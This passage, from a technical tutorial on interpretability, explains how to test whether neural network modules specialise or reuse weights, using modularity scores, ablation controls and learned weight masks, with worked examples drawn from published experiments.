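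Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belong together, and so did downstream measures, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. A set of neurons that responds to one part of the input therefore does not necessarily control one part of the output. A claim that a module is responsible for a subtask could mean either, so the tester has to specify which.

Lange and colleagues also found that a high Q can result from neurons duplicating one another. Dropout raised Q more than any other training method they tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of one another, perhaps because this let the network keep working when dropout switched some of them off. They suggest this may also explain why dropout made the networks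 of Filan and colleagues more clustered.

### An experiment with two modules and one shared bit

Béna and Goodman's digit task directly tests whether separate connections lead to separate functions. It is almost ideal for a division of labour, since each module receives its own digit and needs to send the other only one bit, the digit's parity. In the main experiment, each module is a fully connected recurrent network of 25 neurons.

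The experimenters control $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that the network can use. With $n$ neurons per module, there are $2n^2$ connections within modules and $2pn^2$ between them. The share within modules is therefore $1/(1+p)$. By chance it would be one half, so

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

With 25 neurons per module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction:

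| $p$ | Connections in each direction | $Q$ | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 | 33% |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 | 98% |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 | 99.7% |

Béna and Goodman use three measures of how closely each module is linked to each digit. For probing, they freeze the trained network and train a separate small network to name one digit from one module's output. For ablation, they train a readout that names the digits from both modules, then blank out one module and measure how much accuracy drops for each digit. For correlation, they compare a module's activity on pairs of examples that share one digit but not necessarily the other. If the activity is more similar than for pairs in general, the module is linked to the shared digit.

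They rescale each result so that 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Suppose probing module 0 identifies the first digit 91% of the time and the second 37% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are $(0.91-0.1)/0.9 = 0.9$ and $(0.37-0.1)/0.9 = 0.3$. The module's specialisation is the difference, 0.6. The network's specialisation is half the distance between the two modules' values:

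$$F = \frac{|F^0 - F^1|}{2}.$$

If module 1 has the opposite value, −0.6, then $F = 0.6$. If both modules favour the same digit equally, $F = 0$.

Béna and Goodman (2021) describe a problem with probing in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an earlier version of the study. A newly trained readout could name the digits very accurately even when the modules' internal weights were random, because a module's activity retains so much of the original image. They therefore placed a layer of only five neurons between each module and its readout, which is enough to encode the digit but not much else about the image. Running the same probe on an untrained network is a simple way to check for this problem.

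All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, then rose sharply as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. In the 2021 version, with 100 neurons per module, two measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49. The third, based on weight masks, rose earlier but stayed low until Q was about 0.4.

The table suggests why a high Q can coexist with so little specialisation. Q depends on the fraction of connections that lie between modules, while the task depends on how much information passes between modules. At a Q of 0.41, the modules still have about 62 connections in each direction, which can carry far more than one bit. Nothing in the loss discourages the modules from using these connections, and Béna and Goodman found that accuracy rose as they added more of them. Reporting the number of connections between modules, and how often the modules exchange signals, is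 therefore more informative than reporting Q alone.

### When the modules do specialise

Béna and Goodman also varied the inputs, the size of the modules and the layout of the network. Specialisation disappeared when the inputs were correlated, with the two digits often the same, because a module that recognised one digit then had a lot of information about the other. Specialisation was stronger when the inputs were letters and each module received letters from a different set. It should therefore be weaker in networks whose modules handle overlapping material than in those whose modules handle, say, sound and images.

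The effect of module size depends on whether the modules share their inputs. If each module receives only its own digit, it can get information about the other digit only through the connections between the modules, so the number of those connections matters most. If both modules receive both digits, each has access to both however sparse the connections are, and the modules specialise only when each is too small to recognise both digits on its own. Sparse connections may therefore fail to make modules specialise in large networks, where modules often share an input and have capacity to spare.

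The way the network produces its output also affects specialisation. When each module had its own readout and the network used the more confident module's answer, one module often came to make most of the decisions. That module then had to recognise both digits, which lowered measured specialisation. Béna and Goodman point out that having one module decide and the other supply information is itself a division of labour, but their measures detect only a division by digit. A shared readout, or a narrow layer before the readout, increased specialisation.

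Béna and Goodman also measured specialisation at every time step, in networks with separate inputs and a shared readout, and found that it changed while the network processed a single example. With many connections, specialisation fell as soon as the modules first exchanged signals. It fell no further if the images stayed the same, but kept falling if each step brought a new noisy version of them, which made further communication useful. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialise in it. Once the second digit appeared, each module turned to its own digit before specialisation declined again. A single measurement at the final step could therefore miss an earlier division of labour.

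### What a graph score can establish

Groups found from the weights alone have some functional significance. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) disabled such groups in image classifiers and compared the loss of accuracy with that from disabling random groups of the same size in the same layer. An unusually large number of the groups were important, but a typical one was not always so. Disabling a typical group did roughly one and a half times as much damage as disabling a random one in VGG-16, a network trained on 1,000 classes of photographs, but only about half as much in a similar network trained on smaller photographs.

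Hod and colleagues also looked for signs that the neurons in a group work together. For each group, they generated an image to excite it as strongly as possible. A single image could often excite a whole group more strongly than it could a random one, which suggests that the neurons in a group respond to related features. But in most networks, disabling a group was no more selective in which classes it affected than disabling a random one. Connections may reveal neurons that detect similar features without revealing a division into the subtasks a designer has in mind.

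Encouraging separate connections during training gives mixed results. Rossigneux and Haroun divided a layer of an image classifier into four modules and tested an existing training penalty that concentrates weights within modules. They measured how much an image's class reveals about which module responds most strongly, on a scale from 0 to about 1.39. The penalty raised the score only from 0.036 to 0.049, whereas their own loss, which makes modules compete for inputs, raised it to 0.649. The penalty looked better under ablation. They assigned each class to the module that responded most strongly to it and disabled the modules in turn. In the penalised network, a module's own classes lost 21.9 percentage points more accuracy than the other classes, compared with 10.6 points in an ordinary network. However, the classes were spread very unevenly over the four modules.

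A low score does not rule out separate functions either. Patil and colleagues trained networks on a task with four binary inputs, in which two outputs depended only on the first two inputs and the other two only on the last two. The networks learned the task perfectly, but in those with two or three hidden layers, the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were not reliably weaker than the paths between related ones. After repeated pruning, the connections did reflect the division. When the task was instead to name two digits shown side by side, 33 of 36 pruned networks split into two completely separate modules.

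A graph score can show that a network's connections follow a given boundary more closely than expected by chance. It can also show that one module cannot influence another because no path leads from the first to the second. If any connections between them remain, the score cannot show what those connections carry or what either module does.

There is little basis for applying specific thresholds, such as a Q of 0.49, to other networks, because Béna and Goodman studied two small modules on a simple task and did not systematically compare Q with other measures of structural modularity. A more basic problem with transformers is that the score depends on how the tester draws the graph. The experts in a mixture-of-experts layer have no direct connections with one another, so they would look perfectly separate in a graph of the experts alone. But they all read from and add to the same running vector,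 through which they can influence every later layer. If the graph includes the components of that vector as nodes, they link all the experts, and the score depends largely on which module the tester assigns these nodes to.

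## Removing a module and measuring what is lost

Disabling a module and running the network again is the most direct way to find out what the network needs it for, but performance can drop for several reasons. The module may have done the task itself, passed on a signal that another part needed, or only supplied a constant that later layers had adapted to during training. The controls in an ablation test are meant to distinguish these cases.

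### The procedure

1. Choose the subtasks and collect test examples for each. Record how well the intact network does on every subtask, and how well guessing would do.
2. Disable one module, leave all other weights unchanged, and record the score on every subtask. Do not retrain the network, because other parts could then learn the lost job. Repeat this for each module.
3. Enter the results in a table with one row per module and one column per subtask.
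4. For each module, disable many randomly chosen groups of the same size, and record the average damage and its spread.
5. Disable modules in pairs.
6. Run the keep-only test on each module, and compare the result with that of randomly chosen groups kept in the same way.

If nobody knows in advance which module handles which subtask, the tester should match them on one set of examples and measure the damage from removing each module on another. Otherwise chance differences will look like specialisation.

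### A worked example

Suppose a network has two modules of equal size and two tasks, each with ten possible answers, so guessing scores 10%. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Disabled | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| Module A | 40% | 90% |
| Module B | 85% | 45% |
| Random groups (average) | 80% | 80% |

Disabling A costs 55 points on task 1 and 5 on task 2. Disabling B costs 10 points on task 1 and 50 on task 2. One can summarise how selective the damage is with

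$$s = \frac{\text{own drop} - \text{other drop}}{\text{own drop} + \text{other drop}}.$$

The score is $(55-5)/(55+5) = 0.83$ for A and $(50-10)/(50+10) = 0.67$ for B. A score of 1 means that removing the module harms performance only on its own task, and 0 means that it harms performance on both tasks equally. Béna and Goodman used a formula of this form in 2021 for other measures, such as the share of a weight mask that lies in each module.

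The network loses 15 points on each task when a random group is disabled, so the random groups' score is 0. Disabling A does 40 points more damage to task 1 than disabling a random group, and 10 points less to task 2. Disabling B does 35 points more damage to task 2 and 5 points less to task 1, where the network still loses 10 points. B may still play a part in task 1, even though disabling it does less damage there than disabling a random group. A random group half the size of the network contains about half of A, so disabling it should hurt task 1 more than disabling B does if task 1 depends mostly on A.

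The score has to appear next to the drops, because drops of 0.55 and 0.05 points would give the same 0.83. The random groups also show whether one task is more fragile than the other, whatever is removed. If removing them had lowered performance by 50 points on task 1 and 5 on task 2, their score would be 0.82, and A's 0.83 would be unremarkable.

The table shows a double dissociation, since disabling A mainly harms task 1 and disabling B mainly harms task 2. He et al. explain why one half of this pattern alone is weaker evidence. If both tasks depend on the same process, damage to either module might affect both, and the harder task might fail first under any damage. Here, disabling B harms task 2 more, which counts against the explanation that task 1 is simply harder.

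Saha and colleagues also compared double dissociation with recordings of activity. They classified the neurons in their recurrent networks by how much their activity varied in each of two tasks. In networks with one activation function (the nonlinear function each neuron applies), 74% of neurons were specialised, and disabling those specialised for each task gave a double-dissociation index of 0.59. With another activation function, 30% were specialised, but the index was 0.00 because the damage to the other task outweighed the selective effects.

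### What to put in the module's place

Later layers still take input from a disabled module, so the tester has to supply a replacement for its output. The usual choices are zero, the module's average activation, or its activation on another input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage this can do. Deletion removes information that the module carried, and spoofing inserts false information or a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

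Suppose a module's output always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, and the next layer subtracts 5 from it. The module carries almost no information, but replacing its output with zero makes the result of the subtraction −5, when it is normally between −0.1 and 0.1. The rest of the network has never received such a value, so every subtask may fail. Replacing the output with its average does almost no harm.

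Replacing a module's output with its average can also introduce a value the module never produces. For example, if a module outputs 1 for odd numbers and −1 for even ones, its average is about 0. Using its output from another input avoids this problem, but that output may signal "odd" when the number is even, and the network may then give a confident wrong answer.

Li and Janson measured how large these effects are in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They disabled one attention head or feed-forward block at a time and searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced the component's output. For the median component, replacing the output with zero did about nine times as much damage as using this best constant. Using an activation from another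 input did almost six times as much, and using the average activation did three times as much.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant. The expected damage from a randomly chosen replacement is an average over possible constants, so it cannot be lower than the minimum. Li and Janson therefore attribute all damage beyond that minimum to spoofing. Even the best constant may cause some spoofing, and the tester has to search for that constant separately for each module and subtask.

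The most damaging replacement value depends on the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that replacing outputs with zero was too aggressive in a transformer. Zeroing an irrelevant component changes the shared running vector and can disturb later components that matter. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image classifiers, replacing a unit's output with zero did significantly less damage than replacing it with its average. Zero may be a common value for units in such networks, since many respond only to particular features. It is therefore worth checking what a module normally outputs before choosing a replacement.

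The examples used to compute an average also matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing a module's activations with an average, or with activations from other inputs, deletes only information that varies across the reference examples. If every reference example is an addition problem, the average still contains the signal meaning "add". Averaging over examples from all the subtasks removes the difference between "add" and "multiply".

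Sometimes the module will be missing when people use the network, as when a developer deletes parameters reserved for dangerous knowledge. Replacing the module's output with zero is then the right test, even if zero is unnatural, because users will experience the same damage. If the aim is to learn what the module does, it is safer to compare at least two replacements and to distrust damage that appears only with zero.

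### Necessity and sufficiency

A module is necessary for a subtask if the network cannot do the subtask without it. It is sufficient if it can do the subtask with the other modules disabled. Neither property implies the other, as these possible arrangements for addition show:

| Arrangement | Addition without A | Addition with only A |
|---|---|---|
| A does all the adding | Fails | Works |
| A and B each hold a complete adder | Works | Works |
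| A prepares the numbers and B adds them | Fails | Fails |
| B does all the adding | Works | Fails |

The properties a module needs depend on the intended use. Running only a few experts of a mixture-of-experts model requires those experts to be sufficient. To remove a capability by removing a module, the module must be necessary for that capability and unnecessary for everything else.

Passing the keep-only test shows that a module can do the job, but failing it is weaker evidence that the module can't. Béna and Goodman noted in 2021 that a module which has always received input from the rest of the network is unlikely to work alone without some retraining, and that retraining changes what the module does. The keep-only test also replaces most of the network's activations at once, so the choice of replacement matters even more than when disabling a single module.

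Copying a module's activation from one run into another also tests for a kind of sufficiency. Suppose the network is adding 5 and 6, and the tester inserts module A's activation from a run that added 3 and 4. If the answer changes from 11 to 7, A's output is enough to determine the answer. He and colleagues caution that this does not show that A is necessary, since the network might produce the same behaviour by other means.

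### Choosing the random groups

In tests on image classifiers, Hod and colleagues compared each group of neurons with 19 random groups matched to it in size and layer. Matching the layer matters because damage to some layers disrupts the network more easily than damage to others. A group with no special role has a 1 in 20 chance of being the one whose removal does the most damage.

Two measures of the damage from disabling a group are importance and coherence with respect to classes. Importance is the drop in overall accuracy. Coherence is the difference between the largest and smallest drops in accuracy on any class. If disabling a group lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on dogs, 10 on cats and 2 on trucks, this difference is 28.

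To combine the results for a network's $n$ groups, they gave each group a percentile $p_i$, low if it did more damage than most of its random groups, and computed

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

Random groups would give about 0.98. A few very low percentiles can raise $F$ considerably, so they also compared the damage $x$ from each group with the average damage $\mu$ from its random groups, using $2x/(x+\mu)$. This is 1 when $x = \mu$.

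The two statistics can give opposite results. In the classifiers trained on small photographs, $F$ for importance was 1.50, but the other statistic averaged 0.68. Results can also differ between the two kinds of damage. In VGG-16, $F$ was 2.54 for importance but 0.49, below the chance level, for the difference between classes.

In a transformer, the random groups should also contain the same mix of component types as the module. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, matched both the number and type of components. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models they tested, feed-forward blocks make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of those that matter most for a task. Random groups chosen without regard to type would therefore consist almost entirely of attention heads.

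### When a module looks essential but is not specialised

If disabling a module does more damage than disabling random groups of components, the module is important, but it may be important for every task. Li and Subramani's experiments show that this comparison can mislead. They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each task, they used an automatic method to find the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that contributed most to the answers, then disabled the ones that recurred across examples. For most tasks, this did clearly more damage than disabling matched random components.

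They then disabled the components found for the other tasks. In the invented table, task 1 loses 55 points without A and 10 without B, a gap of 45. In the language models, the average gap between disabling a task's own components and disabling another task's was only 0.7 points with one method of finding components and 5.4 with another. When they used individual neurons instead, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Replacing activations with averages instead of zero did not change their conclusions.

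Most of the components were shared. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of these were feed-forward blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that such blocks may do general work, such as converting tokens into a usable form. Addition was an exception, since disabling the components in the set for addition but not in the set for the comparison task removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

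A module that only passes signals along can look essential, because disabling it ruins every subtask that relies on those signals. The tester can detect this by including subtasks that should not need the module and checking whether their scores also fall. The tester can also replace the module with a simple linear function fitted to its inputs and outputs. If the scores recover, the module was doing little more than relaying or rescaling its input.

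If a module makes up 60% of a network, disabling it may reduce every score to chance, but so may disabling a random 60%, in which case comparing the two is uninformative. It is then better to disable increasing fractions of the module, alongside random groups of the same sizes, and to compare the damage before the scores fall to chance.

### When the test hides a function

A module can do a job without being necessary for it. The network may contain a second copy, or other parts may compensate once the module is removed, even though no weights have changed. He et al. list this self-repair as one reason why changing a component may not affect behaviour as expected. If removing a module intended for dangerous knowledge causes only a small drop in performance, the module may still have held that knowledge.

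Disabling modules in pairs can reveal whether one backs up the other. Suppose disabling A lowers the score by 2 points, disabling B lowers it by 3, and disabling both lowers it by 60. The joint loss is 55 points more than the sum of the single losses, so each module can probably compensate for the loss of the other. Single removals can't show this, because a module with a backup can look the same as one that does nothing. If each single removal lowers the score by 50 points and the joint removal also lowers it by 50, the two modules may be steps in a process that fails when either is missing.

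Testing every combination of modules quickly becomes impractical. Twenty modules form 190 pairs, but more than a million combinations in all. Béna and Goodman cite work in neuroscience showing that single lesions can lead to wrong causal conclusions, even when they produce a double dissociation, so it makes sense to test at least the pairs whose modules receive similar inputs or are active on the same subtask.

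### Tests on modules formed by a wiring cost

Two studies from 2025 encouraged modules to form by penalizing long connections, and then disabled those modules. Neither study fixed the module boundaries in advance, so both used the Louvain method to search for groups in the trained networks. The method looks for a division with a high Q score.

Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, placed 131 recurrent neurons at random points on a circle and penalised long, strong connections. The network had to recognise human activities, such as walking, sitting and falling. It formed four modules, which were more distinct than any in networks trained without the penalty. The penalty also tended to improve accuracy.

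Disabling any one of three modules left the network almost unable to recognise walking. For two of the three, disabling the module did not reduce accuracy on falling and sometimes increased it. The increase could mean that the module had been interfering with the recognition of falls, but a damaged network will also get more falls right if it answers "falling" more often, so the tester should record how often it gives each answer. An increase also counts as a negative drop, which can push the selectivity score above 1. With drops of 50 and −5, for instance, the score is $55/45 = 1.22$.

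Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. Their networks controlled an agent moving through a small grid. In one task it had to reach the correct one of two keys, and in two others it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. They gave each neuron a position and added the penalty

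$$L_{cc} = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\big((d_{ij} - 0.95)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two neurons, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Distances range from 1, for neurons directly opposite each other in neighbouring layers, to about 1.41. A weight of 1 therefore costs nearly eight times as much over the longest distance as over the shortest. During training, the algorithm also swapped neurons' positions whenever this reduced the penalty, and it later pruned weak connections.

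Separate modules formed for moving along different axes. To disable one, Soligo and colleagues set all its parameters to −50. In a strongly penalised network for the key task, this had the following effects over 10,000 attempts:

| Disabled | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Vertical module | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Horizontal module | 97% | 3% | 39% |

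The apparent double dissociation in the table does not show that the remaining skill is intact. The two shares of moves have to add up to 100%, so suppressing one kind of move raises the other's share. Soligo and colleagues note that the share of moves ending in failure did not rise in the obstacle tasks, but an agent that wanders makes more moves per attempt, which by itself lowers that share. A better test would use only attempts in which the target lies straight ahead along the axis of the remaining module.

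Setting a module's parameters to −50 is also a harsh intervention. Each module includes the output neurons for its own moves, so the change may suppress those moves directly, whatever the rest of the module does. Soligo and colleagues report no control that disables random groups with the same number of neurons in each layer, including the output layer. Such a control would show how much the module boundaries matter. Soligo and colleagues suggest that changing activations instead of parameters may work better in more complex networks, where it will be important to keep a module's outputs within their normal range.

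They also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module. In a network for the three-dimensional obstacle task, setting a module to −50 cut the success rate from 77% to between 40% and 53%, while reversing its signs cut it to between 9% and 39%. The reversed module could steer the agent the wrong way, so the larger drop reflects misdirection as well as the loss of the module.

A weaker penalty produced modules that were less separate. In another network for the key task, disabling one module reduced up/down moves from 50% to 5%, but disabling the other reduced left/right moves only from 50% to 28%. Disabling this second module still cut the success rate from 99% to 16%, so it was the more important module even though its effect was less selective.

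Separation reduced performance in some tasks. At the penalty strength where modules emerged, the success rate was 11.4% lower on average in the two-dimensional obstacle task and 12.5% lower in the three-dimensional one, but only 0.8% lower in the key task. Training took 17% longer, although the finished networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters.

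## Finding the weights a subtask uses and checking whether they are reused

Ablation cannot show whether two occurrences of a subtask use the same weights inside a module, so Csordás and colleagues learn a weight mask for each occurrence. They look for weights instead of neurons because two functions can pass through the same neuron using different weights, in which case the neuron does little more than relay signals.

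### Learning a mask

1. Train the network on the full task until it does well, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight $w_i$ a number $l_i$ that sets its probability of staying on, $\sigma(l_i) = 1/(1+e^{-l_i})$. Start all the probabilities at 0.9.
3. At each training step, draw an on-or-off choice for every weight from these probabilities, set the "off" weights to zero, and compute the loss on examples of one subtask only.
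4. Adjust the numbers $l_i$ to reduce this loss plus a penalty, $\alpha \sum_i l_i$. The penalty pushes every probability down, so a weight tends to stay on only if the subtask needs it.
5. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5. These form the mask.
6. Test the network on every subtask, first with only the weights in the mask and then with only the weights outside it (the inverted mask).

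Step 4 has a technical obstacle. An on-or-off choice changes in a jump, so training has no slope to follow. Csordás and colleagues therefore compute a smooth value

$$s_i = \sigma\left(l_i - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\right),$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The weight is on when $s_i$ exceeds 0.5, which happens with probability $\sigma(l_i)$. To work out how to adjust $l_i$, the training algorithm treats the choice as if it were $s_i$ itself. The mask still has to be on or off when the network runs, because a mask that could halve or double weights might build a function that the network never had. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes a current method that uses the same kind of random mask, applied both to a network's weights and to the connections between its components.

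The result depends on the penalty strength, $\alpha$. If the penalty is too weak, the masks keep weights that the subtasks don't need, so two subtasks appear to share more weights than they do, while too strong a penalty removes essential weights. Csordás and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by training a mask on the full task. They raise $\alpha$ until performance starts to fall, then lower it until the masked network reaches, say, 95% of its original performance.

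### Measuring overlap

Two numbers describe how much two masks $M_1$ and $M_2$ have in common:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_1 \cap M_2|}{|M_1 \cup M_2|}, \qquad \text{IoMin} = \frac{|M_1 \cap M_2|}{\min(|M_1|, |M_2|)}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of weights two masks share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides it by the number in the smaller mask. Suppose the mask for addition has 100 weights, the mask for multiplication has 400, and they share 80. Together they cover $100 + 400 - 80 = 420$ weights, so the IoU is $80/420 = 0.19$ and the IoMin is $80/100 = 0.80$. The IoU is low mostly because the masks differ in size. Even if the multiplication mask contained all of addition's weights, the IoU would be only 0.25.

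Interpreting either number requires knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. In a network of 1,000 weights, two random masks of these sizes would share 40 weights on average, so 80 is twice the chance level. In a network of 500 weights, they would share 80 on average. Training two masks for the same subtask and measuring how well they agree also helps. When Csordás and colleagues did this with image classifiers, the average IoU was 93%.

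Even with these checks, nobody knows in advance how many weights two subtasks ought to share, so Csordás and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy. If a network specialises, it should fail at multiplication when it keeps only the weights in the addition mask, and it should still multiply when the mask is inverted to remove those weights. If a network reuses one adder for both $a+b$ and $c+d$, removing the weights behind one sum should also ruin the other.

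### One network that adds and multiplies, and one that adds twice

To test specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. One type of network was feedforward with five layers. The other was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains from step to step. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over ten networks of each type.

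| Weights left on | Feedforward, addition | Feedforward, multiplication | LSTM, addition | LSTM, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition mask | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| All except addition mask | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication mask | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| All except multiplication mask | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

With only the weights in one operation's mask, each network performs that operation and fails at the other. This can happen even when the two operations share most of their weights, because losing the few weights that only multiplication needs is enough to stop a network from multiplying. When the masks are inverted to remove addition's weights, the feedforward network still multiplies fairly well, but the LSTM can barely add or multiply. Most of the sharing was in the input and output layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition,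 so the intersection over union (IoU) of their masks could not have exceeded 0.26.

To test reuse, they trained networks to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. Both tasks used the same operation and range of numbers, so one adder could have handled both.

| Weights left on | Feedforward, first sum | Feedforward, second sum | LSTM, first sum | LSTM, second sum |
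|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-sum mask | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except first-sum mask | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Second-sum mask | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except second-sum mask | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

Removing the weights used for the first sum left accuracy on the second at 94% in the feedforward network and 100% in the LSTM, so both networks had learned addition twice. The LSTM did so even when it received the two pairs one after the other and could have used the same adder for both.

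The two sums have separate inputs and outputs, so they cannot share weights in the first and last layers, which guarantees some independence. When Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask only in the hidden layers, the LSTM computed the second sum correctly 97% of the time and the first sum 16% of the time. The feedforward network's accuracy was 62% and 7%, so its hidden layers were less clearly separated. When they also switched on every weight in the first and last layers, accuracy was about 90% on both sums. This suggests that the networks contain several redundant ways of computing each sum and that a mask finds only one of them.

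A method that always finds separate weights would have given the same result, so they also ran a positive control. In a trained feedforward network, they copied the first pair's input and output weights to the second pair, which forced both sums through the same hidden weights. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in the hidden layers. Networks with too little capacity for the task also share more weights, so sharing in a small module may result from limited capacity rather than a tendency to reuse weights.

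### Why the same function is learned twice

The operations that shared inputs and outputs had more weights in common than the two identical sums did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the data enter and leave the network than on which operation it performs.

They found the same tendency in a network that learned 11 tasks, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different order. Only the first layer has to change to undo a new scrambling, so the later layers could serve all 11 tasks. They made this reuse easy by giving the network a new first layer for each task. Each new task still shared less than 20% of its later-layer weights with earlier tasks while free weights remained, and sharing increased only after these ran out. The tasks shared far more weights when each new mask started with a strong preference for weights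 already in use, but a designer usually doesn't know which weights a new task should reuse.

Another experiment used SCAN, a set of commands that a network must translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues trained networks on commands of every kind, so the weights could handle them all. They then trained a mask on a restricted set in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs also appeared in combinations. The restricted set contained every rule needed for "jump twice", but the masked networks did much worse on commands that combined "jump" with other words. In the output layer of the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the weights for "JUMP". They infer that the network had stored separate weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule for "twice". But the network may have had a general rule, and the mask may have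 removed only the weights that connect "jump" to it.

They attribute the lack of reuse to the same weights having to both route and transform data. To use one adder for both sums, a network must deliver $a$ and $b$ to it in the same form as $c$ and $d$, and then send each result to a different place. An ordinary network can move data only by multiplying them by weights, which usually changes their form, so learning a second adder is easier. Attention moves data between positions, so a transformer can use one multiplier for both products in $ab + cd$. But computing $abc$ requires multiplying twice in succession, and successive layers have different weights.

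An experiment in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* fits this explanation. The experimenters extracted the addition weights and the multiplication weights from a network trained on several arithmetic tasks. They computed $a+b$ with the first set, rounded the result to binary digits and fed it with $a$ into the second set, which gave $a(a+b)$. When the original training had penalized large weights strongly enough, this combination was at least as accurate as the full network without any retraining, so the parts were reusable once the experimenters routed the data between them.

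### Applying masks to built-in modules

If a designer intended module A for addition, most of the addition mask should lie inside A. Béna and Goodman measured this in 2021 for their two modules that each receive a digit. The share of module $n$ in the mask for subtask $k$ is

$$M(n,k) = \frac{|S_k \cap \theta_n|}{|S_k|},$$

where $S_k$ is the set of weights in the mask and $\theta_n$ the set of weights in the module. Suppose A contains half of a network's weights, the addition mask has 200 weights, and 170 of them are in A. The share is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for a random mask. If A also holds 120 of the 600 weights in the multiplication mask, its share there is 0.20. The module's selectivity is then $(0.85 - 0.20)/(0.85 + 0.20) = 0.62$. If A contained 80% of the network's weights, a share of 0.85 would be close to chance.

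Béna and Goodman fixed the size of the mask instead of penalising each weight. Training gave every weight a score, and the network ran with only the 5% that scored highest. Masks for different subtasks are therefore the same size, but if a subtask needs only 1% of the weights, the rest of its mask consists of weights it doesn't need, which may lie anywhere in the network. They chose 5% because it was the largest size at which each digit's mask fell entirely within its own module when only one connection ran each way between the modules. The top of their scale therefore depends on this choice, and they note that the result also depends on settings such as the learning rate.

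A share near 1 does not prove that the subtask depends on the module. The penalty removes spare copies from the mask, so a second adder could exist in module B without appearing in the mask. To look for one, a tester can switch off all of module A and train a new mask on the remaining weights.

The share of each mask's weights that lies in a module also doesn't show whether those weights are reused. The masks for $a+b$ and $c+d$ might both lie entirely in A and still have no weight in common, which would mean that A contains two adders. The tester therefore has to compute the overlap between the masks inside A and check whether removing one sum's weights also disables the other sum. Csordás and colleagues expect built-in modules to have this kind of duplication. In designs whose modules exchange a single vector, an adder has to read its two numbers from particular positions in that vector,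 so an adder for $a$ and $b$ may not work for $c$ and $d$.

### Masks that work in untrained networks

The main objection to weight masks is that they can create a function instead of finding one already in the network. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) cites work showing that even networks with random weights contain subnetworks that perform tasks well. A network with 1,000 weights has $2^{1000}$ possible masks, and choosing among them is a kind of training.

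Csordás and colleagues checked whether the masks had built new functions by applying the finished masks to only about half of the layers. If one had, its layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward network on the two sums, perhaps because masking only the early layers cut off some of its redundant pathways halfway.

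The objection is also weaker against their main result on reuse than it may seem. The weights that computed the second sum with 94% or 100% accuracy were left over from a mask trained on the first sum. Nobody had selected them for the second sum, so the choice of mask cannot have created their ability to add.

A more general safeguard is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network with the same architecture. Béna and Goodman found that masks performed substantially better in trained networks than in untrained ones. For built-in modules, the tester should compare the shares and overlaps as well as the accuracy, because these can show a pattern even in an untrained network. If only module A receives the numbers to be added, any working mask for addition has to use A, whether or not the network is trained. *Double-Scoring* (2026) reports that masks trained on one frozen network overlap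 more when the tasks are similar. The masks for diagnosing breast cancer from ultrasound and classifying skin lesions had many weights in common. Overlap therefore shows that a network has learned to reuse its weights only if it exceeds the overlap in an untrained network.

### Looking for the steps within a task

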